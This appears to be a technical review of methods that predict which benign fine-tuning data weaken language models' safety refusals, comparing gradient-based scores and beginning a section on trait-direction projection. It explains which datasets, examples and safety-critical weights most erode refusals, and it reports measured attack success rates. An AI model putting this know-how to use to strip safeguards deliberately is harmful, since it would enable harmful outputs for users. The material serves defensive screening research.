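# Predicting which fine-tuning data weaken a model's refusals: gradient similarity compared with persona-vector projection

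## How harmless training data weaken refusals, and how the damage is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on billions of tokens of ordinary text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training includes safety training, in which developers demonstrate or reward the answers people want until the model declines requests for help with, say, a robbery and still answers harmless ones. Each declined request counts as a refusal.

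Customers often fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on their own examples, so that it writes in a house style or handles a particular kind of problem. Fine-tuning can undo part of the safety training even on benign data, which contain no harmful requests or answers. The resulting loss of refusals is called safety erosion.

Some harmless datasets weaken refusals more than others. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, declines to explain how to rob a bank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, and it began to outline a plan for the robbery. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it still declined. Nothing in either dataset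 suggests that robbing banks is acceptable, so predicting which one will weaken the refusal requires a method other than reading the data carefully.

### What a training step changes

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that go by the single symbol $\theta$. The loss on an example measures how improbable the model finds the example's answer. For a request $u$ and an answer $a$ it is $-\log p(a \mid u; \theta)$, which is small when the model gives the answer a high probability. Fine-tuning on $m$ examples looks for the weight change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the total loss smallest:

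$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

This expression has no term for refusals, so if a weight change lowers the loss on recipes and also raises the probability of an answer about bank robbery, the training procedure does not detect the second effect.

The gradient of an example $z$, written $\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$, has one entry per weight. It gives the direction and size of the weight change that would most increase the loss on that example, and training steps the opposite way:

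$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A recipe and a set of burglary instructions both have gradients over the same weights, so one can compare those gradients directly.

Activations are the vectors of internal values that a model computes at every layer for every token it processes. They change with each input, unlike weights, which change only when the model is trained. Directions in activation space often correspond to recognisable properties of the text.

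Many experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix $W$ the new effective matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. With $r = 16$, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries (nearly 17 million) gets about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than one per cent of the original. That is still plenty to remove refusals.

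### Ordinary data, weaker refusals

The effect became widely known through Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over either Alpaca or Dolly, a similar collection with human-written answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 scored as most harmful. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly.

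Openly harmful data weaken refusals more, and a hundred such examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo to a harmfulness rate of 91.8%, but a provider may catch those examples by inspection. Toxicity filters such as Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service flag clearly harmful content. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that these filters were not designed to detect benign examples that weaken refusals. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used keywords to remove harmful-looking entries from Alpaca and Dolly, and still found a hundred remaining examples that did far more damage than a hundred random ones. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models acting as safety judges also struggle with such data, and argues for a signal of how an example changes the model.

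In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones generated by the model under test, Llama-3.2-1B. Training on these answers did much less damage than training on the originals, so neither the questions nor fine-tuning itself was the main cause. The damage seems to depend on how the training answers differ from those the model would have given anyway. That difference depends on the model as much as on the data, which is a reason to expect that the text of a dataset alone will not be enough to predict the damage.

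### Which datasets do it, and in which models

Cao and colleagues ran the broadest study so far, producing 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Seven of the models make up the main experiment, and the eighth is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. They trained all eight with LoRA on five benign datasets, three times per dataset with different random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run). They also fine-tuned all the weights of two models on three of the datasets. Harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

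Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general instructions, with Code-Alpaca focused on programming. GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, each cover a single task. The figures are percentages of harmful compliance after LoRA training, given as a range from the lowest to the highest of the three seeds.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
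| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.4–59.0 | 34.0–57.6 | 35.8–42.7 | 0.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 24.7–26.4 | 24.7–32.3 | 23.3–33.7 | 2.8–3.5 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 63.5–67.7 | 46.2–51.7 | 77.4–91.7 | 21.9–25.0 | 22.6–28.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18.1–23.6 | 9.7–18.1 | 13.9–15.3 | 4.5–5.9 | 1.7–4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 19.4–29.2 | 29.2–47.6 | 6.9–11.8 | 24.3–35.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 16.3–24.0 | 11.1–19.1 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 | 1.0–1.4 |
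| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 16.3–21.9 | 13.9–16.7 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 0.7 | 16.7–21.9 | 11.1–17.4 | 18.1–20.5 | 1.0–2.1 | 0.3–2.8 |

On the seven main models, Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. GSM8K did so only in OLMo-2-13B, in all three runs, and MedQA never did. Training all the weights weakened refusals more than LoRA did, and left the two models trained this way complying with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. In the LoRA runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step and that ended with weaker refusals, compliance had already risen by a median of 9 points after 200 training examples, compared with 22 points after all 1,600.

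The OLMo row deserves a second look. In that model GSM8K does more damage than Code-Alpaca, and in every other model the order is the reverse. A score that depends on the text alone must put the two datasets in the same order for all eight models, so it is bound to be wrong about at least one. Rules of thumb about style run into the same trouble. He and colleagues found lists, bullet points and mathematics over-represented among the most damaging examples for Llama-2, yet GSM8K left six of the seven main models here about as safe as before. (The training recipes differ as well as the models, so this is no direct contradiction.)

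Qi and colleagues suggested that harmless data weaken refusals because the model forgets its safety training, or because training for helpfulness conflicts with it. Cao and colleagues have since found that the models' activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning.

### Measuring the damage

Researchers measure safety erosion by giving a model a fixed list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and having a judge label each answer. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards, but many of the tests make the requests directly. Cao and colleagues call their ASR harmful compliance. They used 288 requests from two public lists, AdvBench and HarmBench. A language model labeled each answer as a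 refusal, a deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text, and only compliance counted toward the rate. No human checked the labels, but a second model from another company agreed with the first on 98.7% of the answers after LoRA training and on 93.3% after full fine-tuning, where the answers were less fluent.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured ASR. For one set of fine-tuned Llama-2 models, He and colleagues report an ASR of 95.8% when they count every answer that lacks a stock refusal phrase, and 66.5% when they count only answers to which GPT-3.5 gives the highest harmfulness score. Judges can also label meaningless answers as harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The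 model then tended to answer safety questions with single letters too, and Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe. The version that did best on the science questions had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, against 27.0% for the original model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute such increases to the judge treating lost capability as unsafe behaviour.

The measured damage also depends on the test set. Li and colleagues found that after training on 1,000 random Dolly examples, Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 54.0% on DirectHarm4, 51.0% on HarmBench and 29.3% on HEx-PHI. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after training on GSM8K, the same model looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, both of which are sets of harmful requests.

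Comparing ASRs within a single set-up is safer than comparing them across papers, because differences in procedure can produce very different results. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, also trained Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca with LoRA, and the average ASR rose by 1.6 points, from 18.8% to 20.4%. In Cao and colleagues' grid, the rise for the same model and dataset is between 34 and 58 points. Pandey and colleagues used automatically optimised jailbreak prompts, which already worked on the original model nearly a fifth of the time, and they stopped training once the loss had fallen to a set level. Either choice could shrink the measured change, and nobody has separated their effects.

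The measured damage also depends partly on chance. In the LoRA runs of Cao and colleagues, the rate of compliance with harmful requests varied across the three seeds for each model and dataset by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. The largest difference was for Qwen3-14B trained on Code-Alpaca, which complied with 10.1%, 13.2% or 35.8% of harmful requests depending on the seed. In 4 of the 40 pairs of model and dataset, the seeds fell on both sides of the 10-point threshold. Full fine-tuning can produce even more variation, with Llama-3.1-8B trained on Dolly ranging from 53.5% to 84.4%. Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the seed moved a smaller model's result between 73% and 82%. Repeated tests of the same trained model also varied when it sampled its answers at random.

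This limits what a test of any predictor can show. If a researcher trains a model once on the examples that a score ranks as most dangerous and once on random examples, the seeds alone could make the first version ten points worse, though probably not forty. Small differences between two rival scores therefore mean little unless the researcher repeats each training run several times.

### Ranking examples and ranking datasets

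Prediction can mean two tasks. The first is ranking the examples within a dataset, which a company needs when it has settled on the dataset but may want to remove the worst part. The usual test is to train one copy of the model on the highest-scored examples and compare it with a copy trained on random or low-scored ones. He and colleagues did this with 100 examples at a time, and *DataShield* (2026) reports results for the 1,000 highest-scored and 1,000 lowest-scored examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* that success at the extremes reveals little about the examples in between, and they propose a graded risk score for every example.

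A company choosing between Alpaca and GSM8K needs a ranking of whole datasets. A method that scores individual examples may not provide one, because it can rank the examples within Alpaca correctly even if its scores can't be compared with those for GSM8K's arithmetic problems. The damage may also depend on how examples combine. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that 100 random examples from one cluster of similar, list-style questions did 15.7% more damage than 100 examples chosen individually for their closeness to harmful data. Adding up separate scores would miss the similarity among training examples, because it is a property of the set. There is also less evidence about whole datasets than about individual examples. Pandey and colleagues looked for features that correlate with a higher ASR across six datasets, so each correlation is based on six data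 points.

Two kinds of score depend on the model as well as the text. One compares an example's gradient with the gradients of harmful answers, or measures how much of that gradient falls on the weights that refusals depend on. The other measures how far an example lies along a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as evil or sycophancy. Both can be computed before fine-tuning begins. Which predicts the loss of refusals, and for which models?

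## Scoring data by their gradients

A gradient score estimates whether training on a candidate example $z$ would also make the text of a harmful example $z'$ more probable. For instance, $z$ might be a question about houseplants with its answer, and $z'$ a request for burglary instructions with the instructions written out. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method for tracing a model's predictions back to its training examples. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted TracIn to pick data that teach a language model a chosen skill. Building on both papers, He and colleagues applied gradient scores to safety erosion.

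### From one training step to a score

When the weights change only slightly, by $\Delta\theta$, the loss on the harmful example changes almost in proportion:

$$\ell(z';\theta+\Delta\theta) - \ell(z';\theta) \approx \langle \Delta\theta,\ \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta) \rangle$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. The angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add up the results. For one training step on $z$ at learning rate $\eta$, $\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$. Substituting this and reversing the signs gives the basic score:

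$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx \eta\, \langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta) \rangle$$

The left side is how much the loss on the harmful example falls. Suppose a model had only two weights, with gradients of (3, 1) for the houseplant question and (2, −1) for the burglary instructions. Their inner product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so at a learning rate of 0.01, one step on the houseplant question would lower the loss on the burglary instructions by about 0.05. If the second gradient were (−2, 1), the same step would raise that loss by about 0.05.

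The error in this estimate grows with the square of the step size. Garima and colleagues compared estimated and actual changes in loss at each step on a digit-recognition network with 240,000 weights, and found a correlation of 0.978. This result supports the estimate for single steps in a small network. Over a whole training run the gradients change, so TracIn adds up the inner products from every step that uses $z$, or from a few saved checkpoints to save computation. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. He and colleagues use only the weights from before fine-tuning, then train for about 25 steps (five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20).

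The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam. Adam scales each entry of its step using running averages of past gradients and their squares, so the weights don't move exactly along the current gradient. Xia et al. replace the gradient of $z$ with Adam's actual step, and get the running averages by first training on a random 5% of the data. He et al. leave out this correction. Neither group uses the curvature of the loss, which influence functions take into account.

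A more serious problem is that the loss on harmful examples can fall while the model still refuses. The burglary instructions can become more probable even though a refusal remains the model's most probable answer. He et al. acknowledge that lowering this loss may not raise the attack success rate, and they changed the score for that reason.

### Short answers and large gradients

An inner product depends on the sizes of the two gradients as well as on the angle between them:

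$$\langle g, g' \rangle = \lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g' \rVert \cos(g, g')$$

An example with a very large gradient can therefore score high even if that gradient's direction only weakly matches that of the harmful data. Large gradients tend to come from examples with short answers. Training code usually averages the loss over the tokens of an answer, so the gradient is an average too, and in a long answer the gradients of different tokens partly cancel. Xia and colleagues found that gradients shrink as answers get longer. When they chose data by the raw inner product, they got mostly short examples and a markedly worse model.

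Wang and colleagues found a second cause in the loss itself. Among Dolly answers of four to nine tokens, the average loss per token ranged from 2 to 12, while for longer answers it was mostly between 1 and 4. The first token of any answer is hard to predict because many openings are possible. In a short answer, the end-of-text marker is also hard to predict, because the model has learned to predict more words. In a long answer, these two high losses are averaged with the lower losses of many ordinary tokens.

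The usual remedy is to divide each gradient by its size, which leaves only the cosine, a number between −1 and 1. Xia and colleagues do this, as do He and colleagues. The cosine discards the size of the gradient, which affects how far a training step moves the weights. Short answers also remain at the top of the ranking. When He and colleagues use hate speech as the harmful reference, the high-ranking Alpaca examples they print include a sum with the answer "8" and an average word length with the answer "5.1429".

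Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, took the opposite course and used the size of the gradient as the score. The inner product of an example's gradient with itself estimates how much a step on the example lowers its own loss:

$$\text{Self-Inf}(z) = \langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta) \rangle$$

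Garima and colleagues had used this quantity to find mislabelled images, which stand out because the model has to change a lot to fit them. Guan and colleagues suppose that safety training leaves a model within a safe region of weights, and that outliers in benign data push it out of that region. Their method needs no harmful reference data at all. But over 90% of the examples it ranked highest had very short answers, so they added a term for the length of the answer $a$ in tokens and called the result Self-Inf-N:

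$$\text{Self-Inf-N}(z) = \log(\text{Self-Inf}(z) + 1) + \log(\text{len}(a) + 1)$$

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this score ranks examples by (Self-Inf + 1) × (length + 1). A one-token answer ties with a 100-token answer only if its Self-Inf + 1 is about 50 times as large. The formula still includes nothing about refusals, so an example can score high because it is in a rare language or because its answer is wrong.

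It is also unclear whether short answers weaken refusals enough to justify their high scores. Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples with answers of fewer than four tokens and found far more harmful output and fewer refusals. When they asked a model trained on one-token answers to recommend an addictive medicine, it named only cocaine. Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen3-8B. They sorted Dolly by answer length into five groups of 1,000, and the group with the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, produced the lowest ASR, 1.8%. The two experiments used different models, numbers of examples and judges, and one-word answers are hard to judge anyway. Length alone looks like a poor predictor, so a score that mostly tracks length would also predict poorly.

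### The first ten tokens

He and colleagues compute each gradient from only the first ten tokens of the answer. Those tokens are usually enough to tell a refusal ("I'm sorry, but") from an answer that complies. Training on a list that begins with "1." may teach the model to open with something other than an apology, which would help explain why lists rank so high.

They also tried five tokens. The 100 highest-ranked examples then led to an ASR of 44.8%, compared with 54.8% for ten tokens, while the 100 lowest-ranked led to an ASR near 6% in both cases. Changing the random seed can produce a ten-point difference, so this is weak evidence that using ten tokens is better than using five, and it doesn't compare ten tokens with the whole answer. *DataShield* argues that the parts of a benign answer that weaken refusals often come later than the tenth token. Its evidence is that two-sided anchoring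 reached lower ASRs in the paper's tests, but the two methods differ in much more than the number of tokens.

### Subtracting the similarity to refusals

A harmful answer and a refusal of the same request are both written in fluent English, follow the same question, and use a chat format. Their gradients therefore overlap, and a benign example may resemble the harmful answers only in these shared features. When He and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly by similarity to harmful answers alone, fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked examples damaged the model's safety more than fine-tuning on the highest-ranked.

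Two-sided anchoring removes the shared part. He and colleagues take ten harmful requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer, and average the normalised gradients to get $g_{\text{harm}}$. They then pair the same ten requests with refusals and average again to get $g_{\text{safe}}$. A candidate with normalised gradient $g(z)$ scores

$$s(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}} \rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}} \rangle = \langle g(z),\ g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

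Suppose again that the model has only two weights, with $g_{\text{harm}} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0.8, 0.6)$.

| Candidate gradient | Similarity to harmful answers | Similarity to refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.2 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.60 | −0.80 | +0.2 |

The first candidate is by far the most similar to the harmful answers, but it scores 0 because a training step on it makes refusals more probable to the same degree. The second is less similar to the harmful answers, but it scores +0.2 because it is even less similar to the refusals. The third also scores +0.2, although a step on it makes both kinds of answer less probable. The score measures only the shift from refusals to harmful answers, which is reasonable if those are the only two ways a model can respond, but a model may also start to ramble or change the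 subject.

Real cosines are much smaller than these because most gradients in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. He et al. report an average similarity to harmful data of 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and −0.04 for random selections, so the ranking depends on small differences.

The ranking also depends on the reference examples. With ten requests about illegal activities as the reference, 45 of the 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples asked for a list. With ten hate-speech requests instead, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions. Using five harmful reference examples instead of ten lowered the ASR after training on the top 100 from 54.8% to 17.1%. Guan and colleagues cite this reliance on hand-picked data as a reason to avoid using references.

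The method from He and colleagues uses two sets of refusals, one of nearly identical refusals and one of more varied ones that explain why the model won't help. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the method for comparison, they subtracted the similarity to each set separately, which gives refusals twice the weight. If both sets had the gradient (0.8, 0.6), the candidate (0, 1) would drop to −0.4 and (−1, 0) would rise to +1.0. Examples that make harmful answers less probable would then rank highest, as long as they reduce the probability of refusals even more. In practice the two sets have different gradients, so the effect is harder to predict, but testing the rebuilt version doesn't quite test the published formula.

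In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure refusals more directly, using the first token of the model's answer to one harmful request. Their safety score $S$ is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". A logit is the value a model assigns to a token before it converts the values into probabilities. They define the harmfulness of a training example as the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of $S$. Since training steps go against the gradient, a positive product means a step on the example lowers $S$.

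This turns out to be two-sided anchoring in miniature. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, so

$$\nabla_\theta S = \nabla_\theta \ell(\text{“Sure”}) - \nabla_\theta \ell(\text{“I”})$$

and the score compares the example with a harmful answer one token long and a refusal one token long, without dividing by the size of the gradient. Compliant answers can begin with "I" as well ("I can help"). Hu and colleagues tried training on harmful answers with that opening and found that the logit of "Sure" still rose considerably. They report that a single request is enough for a reliable score, which sits oddly with the sensitivity that He and colleagues found, unless first tokens vary less from one request to the next than whole openings do.

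Examples with low scores can still weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on 100 random benign examples produced an attack success rate of 83.0% in one set-up. Training on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety still produced a rate of 54.2%. Some of the damage seems to come from almost any fine-tuning, and a score that ranks examples against each other does not measure how much.

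### Looking only at safety-critical parameters

All the scores so far use the gradient over every weight that training can change. Most of those weights may add noise because they have little to do with refusals. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a method for detecting jailbreaks and other unsafe prompts, keeps only the weights whose gradients best distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It starts from only two unsafe prompts and two safe ones.

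They pair each of two safe and two unsafe prompts with the answer "Sure" and compute the gradient. They then split every gradient matrix into its rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices for Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each slice, they average the two unsafe prompts' gradients to get a reference, and measure the cosine between that reference and each of the four prompts' gradients. They keep a slice if the average cosine is more than 1 higher for the unsafe prompts than for the safe ones. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the safe prompts' average cosine must be negative on these slices. About 200,000 slices (8%) pass. To score a new prompt, they pair it with "Sure", take the cosine between its gradient and the reference on each of these slices, and average the results.

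Xie and colleagues tested how each choice affects how well the scores separate unsafe prompts from safe ones. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the area fell from 0.755 to 0.633 when they used the whole gradient instead of the selected slices. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, it was 0.936 with "Sure", 0.914 with "I'm Sorry" and only 0.687 with "I". Xie and colleagues regard "I" as neutral, while Hu and colleagues use it to stand for a refusal. With the version of Llama-2 that had no safety training, the area was 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from random guessing. The signal therefore seems to come from safety training, which is encouraging for predicting when that training will fail.

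Xie and colleagues suggested screening fine-tuning data with GradSafe to catch unsafe prompts, which is a different task from finding benign examples that weaken refusals. For *DataShield*'s comparison, Zhang and colleagues adapted GradSafe to benign data by pairing every training example with "Sure", computing the cosine on the safety-critical parameters and ranking the examples by the result. If "Sure" replaces the example's own answer, as it does in the original detector, two examples with the same question and different answers get the same score. Such a score can't account for Fraser and colleagues' finding that replacing the answers and keeping the questions greatly reduced the damage. *DataShield* similarly argues that a fixed opening such as "Sure" fails to capture what weakens refusals.

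*Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes GradSafe's use of signed cosine similarity and proposes a measure that ignores signs, so two gradients count as similar when they are concentrated on the same weights, even if they point in opposite directions. Ignoring signs may help detect unsafe prompts, but the sign is essential for predicting damage because it distinguishes a training step that weakens refusals from one that strengthens them.

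The weights that help a model recognise a harmful request may not be the ones that produce its refusal. *Tripwire* (2026) raises this objection to earlier work on safety neurons, the units that seem to matter for refusals. A method that sorts harmful from harmless prompts may pick neurons that only correlate with harm, or neurons that matter for everything the model does. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes two other ways to find safety neurons, both of which also rely on correlation. One compares a neuron's activation before and after safety training, and the other looks for neurons that respond to harmful requests but not to harmless ones.

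Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, tested for a causal role. They rate each weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\text{ESI}(\theta_i) = \lvert \sigma(\theta_i)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} S(\theta) \rvert$$

where $S$ is now the average safety of the model's answers to harmful requests, as rated by a judge model, and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation that stands in for how far the weight is likely to move. They then add random noise to the highest-rated weights. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, noise on the top 1% raised the ASR on HarmBench from 15.3% to 59.1%. Noise on 1% of weights chosen at random left it at 15.6%, and the best of four earlier methods reached 37.6%.

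In ordinary models, many of these weights lie in the middle layers, in the value matrices of the attention mechanism, which determine what information passes from one token to another. In mixture-of-experts models, they lie mostly in the expert networks of the late layers. The earlier methods also did much worse on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Adding noise to the top 1% of weights they selected never raised the ASR above 11%, compared with 24.2% for ESI. Anyone applying a GradSafe-style score to such a model would probably need to locate the weights again. Qi, Wu and colleagues protect models by freezing the weights they identified, and report that this kept the loss of safety within 1% during 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. A natural next step would be to measure how much of each training example's gradient falls on the same weights.

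### Comparing an example with whole training runs

He et al. compare an example with gradients taken at a single point, whereas Wang et al. compare it with the total change a training run makes to the weights. Wang et al. call their score SQSD, for sample-level quantification of safety degradation.

They begin with a chat model $\theta_0$ and train two new versions of it. One learns from 3,000 unsafe examples, drawn either from a collection called Aegis or from another called BeaverTails. The other receives further safety training on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, in which people's preferences between answers show the model what to favour. Subtracting the original weights gives a danger direction and a safety direction:

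$$V_{\text{danger}} = \theta_{\text{harmful}} - \theta_0 \qquad V_{\text{safety}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_0$$

To check the directions, Wang and colleagues moved the models' weights along each one and measured how safe the answers were. Moving along either danger direction made all three models less safe. Moving along the safety direction made Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct safer. It made Llama-2-7B-Chat safer only over a short distance, because that model was already very safe.

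The next step is to work out how a training example would change the weights. With LoRA, one step on $z$ changes both small matrices, $A$ and $B$. Leaving out a term that is tiny when the learning rate is small, the change in the effective weight matrix is

$$\Delta W(z) \approx -\eta\,(B_0 \nabla_A + \nabla_B A_0)$$

where $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the current values and $\nabla_A$ and $\nabla_B$ are their gradients. Wang and colleagues compute this for every module $m$, meaning every weight matrix that has a LoRA addition. They scale each change to length 1, project it onto both directions (also scaled to length 1, as the hats show), and add up the gaps:

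$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert},\ \hat{V}_{\text{danger},m} - \hat{V}_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

This method has the same form as two-sided anchoring but uses trained models instead of averaged gradients. Scaling each module separately removes the advantage of short answers, but it also gives every matrix equal weight in the total, even those the example barely changes.

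Wang and colleagues use another Taylor approximation to interpret the score. Without the scaling, and if both directions share a starting point, the gap is roughly proportional to how much more probable the example's answer is under the harmful model than under the safer one. A benign recipe would score high if its wording were more probable under the harmful model. This approximation is much rougher than the one behind the basic score because it spans an entire training run instead of one small step.

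### Choosing where to measure

The same small change in weights can affect a model very differently depending on when in training it occurs. When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on Dolly, its safety fell only slightly at first, even though its weights were changing quickly, and then collapsed. Wang and colleagues therefore compute SQSD at points where safety is most sensitive to weight changes. For the safety direction, they move the original weights part of the way along it, to where the measured slope of safety is steep. For the danger direction, they fine-tune the model on benign data in a pilot run, save a checkpoint every 150 steps, and look for the one where safety falls most per unit of weight change.

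For Qwen3-8B, SQSD scores data using the checkpoint at step 5,850 of a pilot run on 5,000 Dolly examples. With a batch size of eight and ten epochs, the full run takes 6,250 steps, so the Dolly scores came from a model that had almost finished training on Dolly. The same checkpoint was also used to score Alpaca, which shows that the pilot data need not be the data under test. Still, SQSD can predict damage before the final fine-tuning only if someone has already done a long, similar fine-tuning run.

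Wang and colleagues usually took the most sensitive checkpoint, but in 3 of their 12 configurations they took the third or fourth most sensitive. They say they did this when scores from the first choice failed to predict the damage consistently across the dataset. In those cases, they used the outcome that SQSD is meant to predict to help decide how to compute SQSD. A company with a new dataset could not make the same choice without training on parts of the data and measuring the result.

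To find out which parts of the method matter, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used each version of the score, with the BeaverTails danger direction, to rank 5,000 Dolly examples. They then split the ranking into five groups of 1,000 and trained Qwen3-8B on each group.

| Version of SQSD | ASR, highest-scored group | ASR, lowest-scored group | Difference | All five groups in order? |
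|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.3% | 2.6% | 68.7 | Yes |
| Without scaling each module | 13.1% | 0.6% | 12.5 | No |
| Danger direction only | 68.4% | 3.8% | 64.5 | No |
| Safety direction only | 27.1% | 6.2% | 20.9 | No |
| Less sensitive starting point | 38.4% | 1.1% | 37.3 | No |

Scaling matters most. Without it, the highest-scored group had answers averaging only 12 tokens and did less damage than the next three groups. The starting point also matters, since a less sensitive one roughly halves the difference. The evidence for including the safety direction is weaker. Dropping it puts the fourth group ten points above the third, but narrows the difference by only four points, less than changing the seed often does. With the less sensitive starting point, the groups are out of order by less than one point. It would take repeated runs to tell whether the yes-or-no column reflects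 the method or chance.

### What each score requires

All of these scores require access to the model's weights, so a company that fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's service can't compute them, though the provider can. Each score also requires at least one backward pass per example, which computes the gradient by working back through the network from the loss. Hu and colleagues estimate that scoring a dataset takes about as much compute as training on it once.

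| Score | Reference data | Extra training before scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided anchoring | 10 harmful requests, with harmful answers and refusals | None |
| GradShield | 1 harmful request | None |
| GradSafe, adapted to training data | 2 unsafe and 2 safe prompts | None |
| Self-Inf-N | None | None |
| SQSD | 3,000 unsafe examples and a safety-preference dataset | A harmful model, a safer model and a pilot run on benign data |

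Memory can be a tighter limit than time. One full gradient of a seven-billion-weight model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing one for each of Alpaca's examples is impractical. Two-sided anchoring compares each gradient with the stored averages and then discards it, but a new set of references requires recomputing every gradient. Xia and colleagues make gradients small enough to store by using only the LoRA weights, less than 2% of the model. They then multiply by a random matrix that shrinks each gradient to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the inner products. Reddy and colleagues developed SimpleLoRIF, another compact form of the gradient, for datasets too large for the original method.

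## Scoring data by their projection onto a trait direction

Activations take less computation to obtain than gradients, because a model produces them whenever it processes text. Researchers score data along a trait direction, such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), because they expect training on answers far along that direction to move the model the same way.

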